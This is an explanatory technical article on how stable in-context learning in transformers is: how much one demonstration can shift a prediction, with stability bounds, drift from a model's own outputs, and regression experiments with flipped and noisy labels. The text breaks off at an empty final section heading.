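# Stability of In-Context Learning in Transformers

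## What stability means when a model learns from examples in its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. The model's weights, which are numbers set during training, do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the practice widely known with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that typically received 10 to 100 examples of a task. A different choice of examples may produce a different answer, and the stability of in-context learning concerns how large that difference can get.

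### Prompts, demonstrations and queries

The prompt is the whole input text. Each worked example in it, an input together with its output, is a demonstration, and m stands for the number of demonstrations. The query is the new input whose output the model must predict. Here is a prompt with m = 4:

```
The soup simmered for an hour -> foo
a clumsy, forgettable sequel -> bar
the cast is superb throughout -> bar
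The bread cooled on a wire rack -> foo
The rice steamed under a cloth ->
```

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses test prompts that label sentences by topic, such as "foo" for cooking and "bar" for films. When the last sentence is about cooking, the right continuation is "foo". The labels are nonsense words because a model is unlikely to have seen "foo" used to mean cooking during training, so it has to get the pairing from the demonstrations.

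GPT-3 and most language models since are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The central operation in a layer is attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define as a weighted sum. For each position in the text the layer computes a vector q, compares it with a vector k_i from every position i that it may draw on, and forms weights

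w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is Σ w_i v_i, with v_i another vector computed from position i. This is the route by which a demonstration can affect the answer: at the last arrow, attention mixes in information from the lines above. (Vaswani and colleagues call q a "query" as well, but every position has such a vector, and it is not the unanswered line at the end of a prompt.)

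Two more design choices matter for stability. The order of the terms in a sum doesn't affect the result, so Vaswani and colleagues add a vector that depends on the token's position to each token's vector. The order of the demonstrations can therefore change the answer. The model also produces its output one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

### The prompt as data for a learning algorithm

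A conventional learning algorithm takes a list of examples and returns a prediction rule. Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, describe a transformer in the same terms. Write S for the list of demonstrations, x for the query and TF for the transformer. Then

f_S(x) = TF(S, x).

With S fixed, f_S is a rule that maps each input x to a prediction. Changing S changes the rule but not the model's weights. In the running example, S is the four labelled lines and f_S is whatever rule the model then applies to rice, onions or a film review.

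This description assumes very little, since one can rewrite any function of a list and an input in this way. It does not imply that the model carries out a recognisable procedure internally. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning among the proposed interpretations. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) points to evidence against one popular candidate, least-squares regression. Transformers trained to do it in context fail once the distribution of prompts shifts, which should not happen if they really ran least squares. Brown and colleagues had already left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it met in training. We can measure stability from outside the model without settling this question, because stability concerns only how f_S changes when S changes.

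### Algorithmic stability

The standard definitions come from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, who wrote about ordinary learning algorithms, long before transformers. Let ℓ(f, z) be the loss of a rule f on a case z, meaning a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Let S∖i be the list S without its i-th example. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every list S of m examples, every position i and every case z,

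|ℓ(f_S, z) − ℓ(f_S∖i, z)| ≤ β.

Replacing an example amounts to removing one and inserting another, so it can change the loss by at most 2β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

Stability limits the average gap between a model's loss on new cases and its loss on the demonstrations in its prompt. Suppose the demonstrations and a new case are drawn independently from the same source. The new case is then interchangeable with any demonstration, so the expected loss on a demonstration equals the expected loss on the new case if it had taken that demonstration's place. The average gap is therefore exactly the average change in the loss on a case when that case replaces a demonstration. If no single replacement changes the loss by more than 2β, the average gap cannot exceed 2β.

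That settles the average, and an unlucky list could still do worse. Bousquet and Elisseeff deal with this by showing that one example can shift the gap itself by only a small amount, which makes large departures from the average improbable. For losses between 0 and M, with probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen loss ≤ seen loss + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With β = 1/m, M = 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem permits a gap of about 0.06 at m = 10,000 and 0.63 at m = 100. At m = 10 the permitted gap is 2.1, which is uninformative because losses between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) adds that bounds of this form stop being informative once β reaches 1/√m, or 0.1 for a hundred examples. For prompts of ordinary length, the theorem explains why stability helps but does not give a usable error estimate.

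Li and colleagues adapt a weaker condition, error stability, to prompts. It requires that replacing any one of m demonstrations change the expected loss on a new query by at most K/m, for some constant K. They prove that transformers with bounded attention weights satisfy it. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and K is 50, the condition rules nothing out for prompts with 50 demonstrations or fewer, because the expected loss can't change by more than 1 anyway.

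### Three predictors

Three simple predictors show what stability does and does not provide. Every label is a number between 0 and 1, and each predictor ignores the query and uses only the labels in the list.

One predictor outputs the average of the m labels. Replacing a label changes the sum by at most 1, so the output changes by at most 1/m, which is 0.1 at m = 10 and 0.01 at m = 100. Another predictor copies the last label, so changing that label from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1, regardless of m. A third always outputs 0.5, so replacing a label has no effect, but it learns nothing from the examples.

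In their task, each label is independently 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between the answer and the label.

| Predictor | Largest move, m = 10 | Largest move, m = 100 | Expected loss on a new case, m = 10 | Average gap, unseen minus seen, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the labels | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| Copy of the last label | 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
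| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The constant predictor is perfectly stable and has no gap, because its error is the same on cases it has seen and cases it has not. It beats the copying predictor on this task, but if every label is 1, the copying predictor makes no errors while the constant one still loses 0.25 per case. Neither ranking follows from stability, which limits the gap between seen and unseen performance, and a small gap is compatible with any level of error. Stability doesn't make the averaging predictor accurate either. In the cooking-and-films prompt, with foo as 1 and bar as 0, it answers 0.5 to every query because it ignores what the sentence is about.

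Attention can approximate either of the first two rows. If four positions get equal scores q·k_i / √d, each has weight 0.25, and the output is a plain average of their values. If one score exceeds the other three by 5, that position takes about 98% of the weight, and the output is nearly a copy of its value. A real transformer has many layers and other components, but this range of behavior is why limits on the attention weights matter to proofs of stability.

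### Average case, worst case, and what exactly moves

The copying predictor can move ten times as far as the averaging one at m = 10, yet the last column of the table shows the same average gap for both. This is because a randomly chosen replacement hits the last position only one time in m. Copying is therefore no more sensitive than averaging when the effect is averaged over positions, although in the worst case it is as sensitive as a predictor can be. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which is used in practice, shows a similar difference. It labels a new case by a vote among the k most similar examples, so removing a random example changes the result with probability at most k/m. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that its average stability is therefore good, while its uniform stability, measured on the share of the vote, is only the trivial bound. The uniform bound has to cover the case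 where the removed example is the neighbour that decided the vote.

So a report of low sensitivity needs to specify what varied and how the investigators summarised the resulting changes. Li and colleagues take the worst case over lists, positions and replacements, but average over queries. They take the absolute value after averaging, so a replacement that helps on half the queries and does equal harm on the rest counts as no change. Measures based on accuracy have the same weakness. With two possible labels, two prompts that each reach 80% accuracy can disagree on up to 40% of the queries if their errors are on different queries.

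Wang and Xia (2025), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, avoid the cancellation by comparing output distributions on a single query. They draw two independent sets of demonstrations and call the model stable at that prompt length if the two distributions differ by no more than a tolerance τ with probability at least 1 − ξ. With τ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, at least 95% of such pairs must agree to within 0.1. The definition describes typical sets and allows for a rare bad one. Wang and Xia state that it measures robustness to the make-up of the prompt, not average accuracy.

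Stability can be measured on a model's labels or its probabilities, but probabilities are more informative. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that if an algorithm outputs only hard labels and each error has a loss of 1, its uniform stability is 0 if it always returns the same rule and 1 otherwise. Probabilities also show the size of a change. A drop in the model's probability for "foo" from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves the label unchanged, even though it is much larger than a drop from 0.51 to 0.49, which flips the label.

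Stability here concerns changes to the examples in the prompt. Sensitivity to training data is a separate property, measured by changing the training set, training the model again, and comparing the two sets of weights. For example, if one training run produced a model that always answers 0.5 and a run on slightly different data produced one that always answers 0.9, the outcome of training would be highly sensitive to the data even though neither model reacts to its prompt. The two sensitivities are connected in the work of Li and colleagues, who train on sequences in which every example serves as a demonstration for all the later ones. Their bound on the error left over from training therefore depends on stability to changes in the prompt.

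### Four ways to change the demonstrations

The classical theory covers *replacing an example*. For instance, we could replace the line about bread in the running prompt with "The peas boiled for three minutes -> foo". The number of demonstrations stays the same, and every label is still correct.

*Changing a label* keeps the sentence about bread but marks it "bar", so the prompt now contains contradictory evidence. This is a special case of replacement, so a worst-case bound covers it, but an average over correctly labelled replacements does not. The desirable response is also less clear. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites earlier findings that random labels often cause only a modest loss of accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks, perhaps because demonstrations also convey the format and the set of possible labels. The model could be resisting noise, or it could be stable only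 because it ignores the evidence, as a constant predictor does. A model that ignored the evidence could not learn a task with invented labels, since only the labels in the prompt show which group is "foo".

*Reordering* the demonstrations leaves the evidence unchanged. Bousquet and Elisseeff assume that the order of the examples makes no difference, so their theory does not cover this change. A bound for ordered prompts helps only a little. Swapping two demonstrations counts as two replacements, which gives a bound of 2K/m, but a full shuffle may alter all m positions, which raises the bound to K, and K does not shrink as the prompt grows. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of order from the effect of which demonstrations are chosen by testing ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. The average spreads in accuracy are close, at 0.0197 across orders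 within a set and 0.0225 across sets within an order. Longer prompts do not reliably reduce the effect of order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) finds that the spread across orders grows with the number of demonstrations on reasoning tasks, although it stays low on classification.

*Adding examples that the model wrote* differs from the other three because the change comes from the model's own output. Suppose the model wrongly answers "bar" to the line about rice, and the user or an automated system keeps that line in the prompt as a fifth demonstration. The next query is "The onions browned in butter ->". A third of the labeled cooking sentences in the prompt now have the wrong label. If this leads the model to answer wrongly again, and that answer stays too, half of them will be mislabeled.

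### Feedback and drift

Drift is the movement of a model's predictions as its own outputs enter its prompt. The averaging predictor can drift even when its sensitivity to any single example is low. Suppose it starts with 11 labels, six of them 1 and five of them 0, for an average of about 0.545. If it appends the exact average each round, the average never changes. But a language model adds a token to its prompt, not a probability. If the predictor likewise rounds its answer, it appends a 1, which raises the average, so the next answer also rounds to 1. After 89 rounds, the list has 100 labels with an average of 0.95.

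If one of the original labels is changed from 1 to 0, the starting average is 0.455, a difference of 1/11, or 0.09. Every answer then rounds to 0, and after 89 rounds the average is 0.05. The difference between the two averages has grown from 0.09 to 0.90. The bound of 1/m still holds at every step, but it applies to lists that differ in one entry, and after the first round these lists differ in more than one. Li and colleagues face a related problem when the prompt is the trajectory of a physical system. Altering one early disturbance changes all the later states, so their stability condition for that case has to add up all the differences. When the later entries are the model's own outputs, a limit on the accumulated effect of one original example is called recursive stability.

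Drift can mean that a prediction moves away from its starting value or away from the correct answer. If the true share of 1s is 0.545, the rise to 0.95 is drift in both senses. If every true label is 1 and the five 0s were mistakes, the same rise is drift only in the first sense, because it brings the prediction closer to the truth.

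## Proofs that one example has limited influence on a prediction

Li and colleagues' K/m limit on the effect of replacing one demonstration follows from their Theorem 3.2, which covers a simplified transformer. The prompt is a matrix in which each demonstration fills two rows, one for the input and one for the output, and the query fills the last row. Here m counts both the demonstrations and the query, so a prompt has m − 1 demonstrations and 2m − 1 rows. Every row is a vector of length at most 1. Each of D layers applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, which transforms each row separately. The prediction is the last row of the final layer's output.

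The theorem also needs limits on the weights. Attention compares rows x_i and x_j through the score x_i·Wx_j, where W is a matrix of trained weights, and the norm of W is at most Γ/2. Every score therefore lies between −Γ/2 and Γ/2. The layer's other matrices have norm at most 1, so they cannot lengthen a vector. If S and S′ differ in one demonstration, then

|TF(S, x) − TF(S′, x)| ≤ 2C^D / (2m − 1), where C = (1 + Γ)e^Γ.

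If the loss changes at most L times as fast as the output, the theorem gives the stability condition with K = 2LC^D, where C is the per-layer growth factor.

### How attention dilutes a changed example

There are r = 2m − 1 rows. The attention weights are the exponentiated scores, scaled to add up to 1. Any two scores differ by at most Γ, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most e^Γ, and no row's weight can exceed e^Γ/r. With Γ = 0.2 and 199 rows, the largest possible weight is 0.0061, compared with 0.0050 if all rows had equal weight.

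Suppose one row moves by a distance s. Attention mixes that row's content into the query's row with a weight of at most e^Γ/r, so the query's row moves by at most s·e^Γ/r. The change also alters the scores, which shifts weight between rows and moves the query's row by at most another Γs·e^Γ/r. These two bounds add up to Cs/r, where C = (1 + Γ)e^Γ. If Γ = 0, all scores are zero, so the weights cannot shift and attention is a plain average with C = 1.

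After one layer, however, every row may have moved slightly, so the next layer's input can differ in every row. The proof therefore bounds the total movement, summed over all rows. This total is at most s at the start, Cs after one layer and C²s after two. At each layer, the query's row moves by at most 1/r times the current limit on the total, so after D layers it has moved by at most C^D·s/r. The feed-forward networks don't increase these bounds, because they never increase the distance between two vectors. Two points in a ball of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so setting s = 2 gives the theorem.

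This limit is the same wherever the changed demonstration appears in the list. The proof also leaves out three parts of a GPT-style model: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output; layer normalisation, which rescales vectors; and the causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones. The mask affects the dilution argument. Under plain averaging without a mask, moving the first row by s moves each of the r rows by s/r, for a total of s. With a mask, row i averages only the first i rows and moves by s/i, for a total of 5.9s over 199 rows. The extra factor grows like log r and can recur at each layer, so the proof would need further work to cover masked models.

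### Where the guarantee breaks down

Li and colleagues give an example in which one row's influence on an attention layer's output does not shrink toward zero as the prompt gets longer. The first row is identical to the query's row, and all the others are at right angles to it and score zero. When the matching score is log(r − 2), each of the two matching rows has a third of the total weight, as much as the other r − 2 rows combined. The output's component along their shared direction is then 2/3. Replacing the first row with zeros reduces that component to about 1/2, however long the prompt is. Li and colleagues state that the output moves at least a third as far as the row does, which is correct for small changes but too high for this one. The score needed is only 5.3 for 199 rows and 14.5 for two million. A guarantee that improves like 1/m therefore needs a limit on the attention weights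 that stays fixed as prompts get longer, and it can fail if Γ grows like log m.

This example isn't contrived, because it is often useful for a layer to find the demonstration most like the query and copy from it. Such a layer is sensitive to that demonstration by design.

The guarantee also fails if the last row, which holds the query, changes. If the query row is all zeros, half the other rows equal a unit vector v, and the other half equal −v, their contributions cancel and the output is zero. Changing the query row to εv gives more weight to the rows equal to v, which moves the output by at least ε/5 regardless of the prompt's length. This is not a defect in an ordinary prompt, because a new question may well need a new answer. It matters more when the prompt records successive states of a physical system, since the last state is then both the query and part of the evidence.

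### What the constants come to

With Γ = 0.2 and six layers, C is 1.47 and C^6 is 9.9. At m = 100 the output can move by at most 0.10, which is an informative bound because outputs in the unit ball could otherwise differ by as much as 2. With Γ = 1 and twelve layers, C is 5.44 and C^12 is about 667 million, so the bound falls below 2 only when m exceeds about 330 million.

| Γ | Layers | C^D | m at which the bound drops below 2 | m at which it reaches 0.1 |
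|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 9.9 | 6 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 98 | 50 | 984 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 93 million | 47 million | 930 million |
| 1 | 6 | 25,800 | 13,000 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 12 | 667 million | 330 million | 6.7 billion |

Li and colleagues consider the exponential dependence on depth tolerable because typical transformers are not very deep, and they cite a range of 12 to 48 layers for versions of GPT-2 and BERT. But at 48 layers, the bound is useless even for Γ = 0.2, which is a severe restriction because no row can get more than 1.22 times the weight of another. To put 98% of its weight on one of four positions, as in the earlier example, attention needs a gap of 5 between scores. With Γ = 5, C is 890 and C^12 is about 10^35.

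The published constants are also somewhat too favourable. A new demonstration changes two rows by up to 2 each, so the total change can be 4, but the proof uses 2. A lemma about attention weights is off by another factor of two. Given 100 equal scores, raising one by 0.1 moves the weights by a total of 0.0021, which exceeds the lemma's limit of 0.0012. Doubling that limit repairs the proof and makes the growth factor (1 + 2Γ)e^Γ. With both corrections, the bound in the six-layer example rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The corrections do not change the dependence on m or the exponential dependence on depth.

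This table is therefore not a sound basis for choosing the number of demonstrations. Wang and Xia (2025) argue in *Theoretical Bounds for Stable In-Context Learning* that existing methods give no computable guidance on how many examples are enough, and their criticism is fair here.

The bound is loose because it multiplies together the worst case at every layer, as if the change always met the largest weight the limits allow and always pushed in the most damaging direction. A trained model may come nowhere near that, so the loose bound is not evidence that real models are unstable. The proof does show where sensitivity can come from. More demonstrations dilute the effect of changing one, sharply focused attention undoes the dilution, and depth gives the change more chances to spread. Experimenters can vary all three. The proof can't predict how large the effect will be in a given model, and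 it is most informative when attention is close to a plain average, which we wouldn't expect in a model that picks out relevant demonstrations.

### From stability to performance on new data

Li and colleagues want the K/m bound for a result about training. They consider a model trained on T tasks, with a sequence of n examples for each. The model predicts every example in a sequence from the ones before it, and the training loss is the average over all nT predictions. The excess risk is the trained model's expected loss on fresh sequences from the same tasks, minus the lowest expected loss that any setting of the weights could achieve. Their Theorem 3.5 shows that the excess risk shrinks at a rate of about 1/√(nT).

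The T in that rate is easy to explain because the tasks' sequences are independent, but the n is harder because the n losses within a sequence share demonstrations and so are not independent.

A predictor that always copies the *first* label shows what can go wrong. Suppose each label is 1 with probability 0.8, as before, and the loss is squared error. The predictor's expected loss is 0.32. But if the first label is 1, the average loss over a long sequence settles near 0.2, and if it is 0, the average settles near 0.8. No single long sequence has an average close to 0.32. A sequence of a thousand examples therefore estimates the expected loss little better than one draw does, and only more sequences would improve the estimate.

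Stability rules this out. Imagine revealing a sequence one example at a time, and let X_i be the expected average loss given the first i examples. X_0 is the true expected loss and X_n is the loss actually observed. The X_i form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected next value always equals the current one. Revealing example i affects X_i in two ways:

- It fixes the loss on example i itself, which is one of n terms. If losses lie between 0 and 1, this moves the average by at most 1/n.
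- It changes the prompt for every later prediction. By the stability condition, the loss on prediction j moves by at most K/j, which moves the average by at most K/(jn).

The sum of 1/j over the later predictions is at most log n, so no step exceeds (1 + K log n)/n. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far a martingale with small steps can move from its starting value. Over n steps of this size, the typical distance between X_0 and X_n is about (1 + K log n)/√n. Averaging over T independent tasks divides this distance by √T.

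This covers one fixed model, but training picks the weights after looking at the data. The last part of the proof therefore extends the bound to all settings of the weights at once. It approximates them by a finite collection and counts how many members the collection needs. For typical architectures, the logarithm of that count grows in proportion to the number of weights, p, so the excess risk is at most of order

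(1 + K log n) √(p / nT),

leaving out other logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The size of K matters a lot here. Li and colleagues train a model with 9.5 million weights on 32 million regression tasks of 40 examples each, for which the square root is about 0.086. The six-layer example above has K = 19.8 when L = 1, and this raises the total to 6.4, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1. To get below 1, K would have to be under 3. The theorem takes K as given, though, so a model whose true K is much smaller than 2LC^D gets the better guarantee, if someone can establish that K.

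The K/m condition is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. A predictor that copies the *last* label violates the condition badly, but its average loss still stabilizes because each label affects only one later prediction.

The guarantee covers an average over tasks and prompt lengths, so it gives no error estimate for a single prompt of, say, 20 demonstrations. An average excess of 0.05 over 40 prompt lengths could come from an excess of 1 at two of those lengths and none at the rest. Li and colleagues list control over individual tasks and specific prompt lengths as an open question.

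It also concerns tasks that the model met in training. For new tasks from the same source, their bound on the excess risk is of order √(p/T), with neither n nor K in it. Longer sequences do not help, because more data about old tasks need not reveal anything about the others. Compare 100 tasks of 1,000 examples with 10,000 tasks of 10. Both supply 100,000 examples, so the rate for familiar tasks is the same apart from the logarithm, but the bound for new tasks is ten times smaller in the second case. (In their regression experiments the number of training tasks does govern the error on new ones, although the number of weights seems to matter little.)

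*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) takes a different approach to generalisation and splits the error into two parts. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the best possible predictor given the distribution of tasks. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the demonstrations, and no model can remove it. For example, if every probability of a 1 is equally likely beforehand, eight 1s in ten labels leave a variance of 0.014 in that probability, and 80 in a hundred leave 0.0016. Stability does not limit the Bayes gap, since a predictor that always answers 0.5 is perfectly stable and its entire shortfall relative to the best predictor is Bayes gap.

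The paper bounds the Bayes gap for transformers with uniform attention in terms of the number and length of training prompts. Uniform attention corresponds to Γ = 0, where the stability bound is strongest. This case is therefore at least rich enough to support a theory of learning, even though language models use attention very differently.

### Demonstrations that depend on one another

The argument so far requires the examples within each task to be independent. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* that this is far from real language, where the tokens in a prompt depend on one another. People also choose demonstrations that go together or order them deliberately.

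Li and colleagues cover one kind of dependence, the trajectory of a physical system. They require the distance between two trajectories from different starting points to shrink at a rate ρ below 1 per step. The effect of a single disturbance on all later states then adds up to at most a constant times 1/(1 − ρ). This factor is 10 for ρ = 0.9 and 100 for ρ = 0.99. It multiplies K, but the 1/√(nT) rate does not change. The argument gives no bound for a system whose trajectories do not converge.

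Dependence between examples can also hurt accuracy, which is a separate problem. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves that one layer of linear attention (attention without the exponential) can never reach zero error on such trajectories, even with unlimited data. When examples of a linear rule are independent, the best attention weights depend on the distribution of the inputs, which training can build into the weights. In a dynamical system, the distribution of the states depends on the matrix that the model has to infer, so that construction fails.

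Shen, Wang and Xiang (2026), in *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning of Transformers Under Non-I.I.D. Scenarios*, drop the assumptions of independence and a forgetting system. They prove stability to examples in the prompt, with the model's weights fixed. They start from a known way of rewriting attention, in which exp(q·k) becomes φ(q)·φ(k) for a suitable function φ whose output is an infinitely long vector. The attention output is then a matrix multiplied by φ(q), and each token in the demonstrations contributes one term to that matrix, divided by Z, the sum of the exponentiated scores. A single step of gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights to reduce a loss, changes a linear model's weights by a sum of the same form.

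Replacing a token replaces one term, so the size of the change depends on 1/Z. Shen and colleagues assume that the exponentiated scores have an upper limit and that their average, given what came before, stays above some positive number. The second assumption means that the context has to remain relevant to the query on average. Z then grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations N, so the effect of one replacement shrinks like 1/N, as before, but without assuming independence.

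For losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, their single-layer bound on the expected loss for the query is

average loss along the demonstrations + β + disc + 5.4/√N.

Here β is the stability term, which shrinks like 1/N, and disc measures how far the query's distribution is from that of the demonstrations. Unlike the bound on excess risk, this one applies to a particular prompt. It is still loose, because the last term alone exceeds 1 until there are 30 demonstrations, and at 1,000 it is 0.17. The discrepancy term may not shrink with more demonstrations. If a prompt contains a thousand labelled film reviews, replacing any one of them may barely change the answer, but that stability is little help when the query is a line of tax law.

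For several layers, the stability term grows only linearly with depth, but the proof's structure gives reason for caution about this seemingly large improvement on C^D. Shen and colleagues add up single-layer results, each of which concerns lists that differ in one item. After the first layer, however, one changed demonstration has altered everything the next layer receives, and C^D accounts for this compounding. Their bound also still depends exponentially on depth through the error from approximating φ with a finite number of random features. They report that residual connections, which their main model omits, would make that error grow linearly instead.

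*A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) leaves out the architecture and assumes that the language model already knows the form of the relation between inputs and answers, apart from an unknown parameter α. The model estimates α from n demonstrations by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed answers most probable. The inputs may depend on one another, as long as each answer follows the same rule given its own input. Under these assumptions, the expected excess risk, here the divergence between the true and inferred distributions of the answer, falls at a rate of 1/n.

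The multiplier on 1/n depends on what Liu and colleagues call sensitivity, which is how strongly the distribution of the answer responds to a small change in α. It is related to sensitivity to a replaced demonstration, but not the same. Suppose each answer is α plus random noise, and the noise in the demonstrations has a standard deviation of 1. Replacing one demonstration with another whose answer differs by Δ moves the estimate of α by Δ/n, whatever the query. If the noise at the query has a standard deviation of 2, the multiplier is 1/8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, and the same prompt gives sixteen times the excess risk. Theorem 3.2 gives one limit for all queries, so it doesn't capture this difference. However, Liu and colleagues' result describes a model that does maximum likelihood estimation, which a given transformer may not do.

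### When the prompt differs from the training data

The discrepancy in Shen and colleagues' work is between the demonstrations and the query, and does not involve the model's training data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of In-context Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead proves a stability bound for transformers trained with mini-batch gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of data at a time. The bound relates stability to the optimisation settings and the smoothness of the loss. It therefore concerns sensitivity to training data, not to the demonstrations in a trained model's prompt.

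Their discrepancy term compares the distribution of prompts with that of the training data. A prompt can differ from the training data without a mismatch between its demonstrations and query, and vice versa. For example, demonstrations and a query in a dialect absent from training match each other but not the training data. Film-review demonstrations are a poor match for a tax-law query, even if both subjects are common in training. Wang and colleagues also find that errors accumulate from token to token, and that generalisation can collapse if nothing limits the length of the prediction.

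*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that transformers reliably succeed on inputs from the training distribution but systematically fail to generalize to arbitrary inputs that determine the answer. For example, two points determine a straight line wherever they lie, so a model that had learned the rule for lines would predict correctly whatever the points' range. Low sensitivity to individual demonstrations would not expose this failure, because a model's error can be about the same whichever points it receives.

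## Tests on small transformers trained from scratch

It is hard to say how much a language model's answer should change when one demonstration changes. Researchers avoid this problem by training small transformers on regression tasks, where they know the correct answer to every query and often the best way to compute it from the demonstrations. They can then compare the model's sensitivity to a changed demonstration with that of the best method.

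*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual design. Each training prompt has a hidden weight vector w and a series of inputs x_i. Both w and each x_i are lists of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label of an input is y_i = w·x_i, and the model must predict each label from its input and the input-label pairs before it. Because w is new in every prompt, the model has to infer it from those pairs. The model is a GPT-2 with 12 layers, 8 attention heads (parallel attention operations) in each layer and vectors of length 256. It is trained for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and no text.

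Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, so a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. Least squares, which chooses the weights that best fit the demonstrations, recovers w exactly from 20 demonstrations, because they give 20 equations in 20 unknowns. The transformer's error is 0.02 at 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 at 40. Memorisation can't explain errors this low, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would give an error of about 0.2.

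They also train models on three other classes of function: linear functions that depend on only 3 of the 20 inputs, decision trees of depth 4, and two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units. The best efficient method for learning the trees is unknown, so they compare the transformer with XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. At 100 demonstrations, the transformer has an error of 0.12, against 0.62 for XGBoost.

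### Replacing one demonstration

Li and colleagues use these four trained models to test whether the effect of one demonstration shrinks as their K/m condition requires. They draw a new input x′, flip the sign of its correct label, and replace the first demonstration with the pair (x′, −f(x′)). They then plot the resulting rise in expected error against prompt length. In all four classes, the rise becomes noticeably smaller once the prompt passes a certain length.

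This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish the 1/m rate, and Li and colleagues say they would need longer prompts to check it. They also describe the flipped example as a coarse approximation of the worst case. A full test would search for the most damaging pair and try it in every position. The first position is a reasonable start because every later position in GPT-2 can attend to it, but testing only that position would miss a model that relies too heavily on the last demonstration.

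For linear functions, we can calculate what the same test would do to least squares.

| Demonstrations | Approximate rise in error from one flipped example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 3.6 |
| 19 to 21 | no finite average |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |

With far more than 20 demonstrations, the rise in squared error is close to 80/m², so it shrinks faster than 1/m. The prediction moves by an amount proportional to 1/m, and because the error before the change was zero, the squared error rises by the square of that movement. Even a perfect least-squares solver would therefore not produce a 1/m curve in this test. A faster decline is compatible with the K/m condition, which only sets an upper limit.

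### The peak at 20 demonstrations

In a transformer trained on noiseless linear functions, Li and colleagues find a similar peak where the number of demonstrations is close to the input dimension d. They think the most likely cause is double descent, in which error rises as the number of examples approaches the number of unknowns and then falls again.

The least-squares case shows why this happens. Suppose one label is wrong by e, and let g be the length of what remains of its input after subtracting the closest weighted sum of the other inputs. The wrong label then moves the fitted weights by e/g. With 10 demonstrations, the remainder can point in 11 independent directions and g is typically about 3.3, so the error shrinks. With 20, only one direction remains, and g is the absolute value of a single standard normal number. It is below 0.1 about 8% of the time, and the error then grows more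 than tenfold. With more than 20 demonstrations, no weights fit every label exactly, and the correct examples limit the wrong one's influence.

So a longer prompt can be much less stable than a shorter one, even when the method is the best one for clean data. The calculation supports Li and colleagues' explanation of the peak but does not prove that the transformer carries out least squares.

### Training with noisy labels

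Li and colleagues also train a transformer on labels with random noise added, and its predictions are much more stable than those of the model trained on clean labels. Noise changes which method is best. For noise with standard deviation σ, the best method in this setup is ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs and y the labels. The added σ² keeps the weights from chasing every label. In a direction where the inputs have combined strength s, least squares multiplies a label error by 1/s, which has no upper limit as s approaches zero. Ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + σ²), which never exceeds 1/(2σ), or 0.5 when σ is 1. Li and colleagues report that a transformer trained with σ = 1 matches the best ridge regression almost exactly.

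Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, add noise to all the labels in a prompt, not just one. They estimate that a model trained on clean data performs comparably to the noiseless case up to about σ = 0.45 for normally distributed noise, a tenth of the typical label size of about 4.5. When the noise adds a fixed positive or negative error to only some labels, the threshold is 0.22, which by their formula corresponds to about 2.4% of labels.

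Cheng and colleagues then train on noisy labels. When the noise in the test prompts exceeds 0.5, these models clearly outperform those trained on clean or nearly clean labels. On clean prompts, the two larger model sizes lose little accuracy from this training, but the smallest, with 3 layers, loses a lot.

The two sets of experiments give different results for the peak. Garg and colleagues find that their model, trained on clean data, shows the double-descent peak when test labels are noisy. Cheng and colleagues report that their model keeps improving near 20 demonstrations, where least squares makes large errors. Both groups train a 12-layer GPT-2 on much the same task, so the size of the peak may depend on details of training.

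### Demonstrations chosen to do damage

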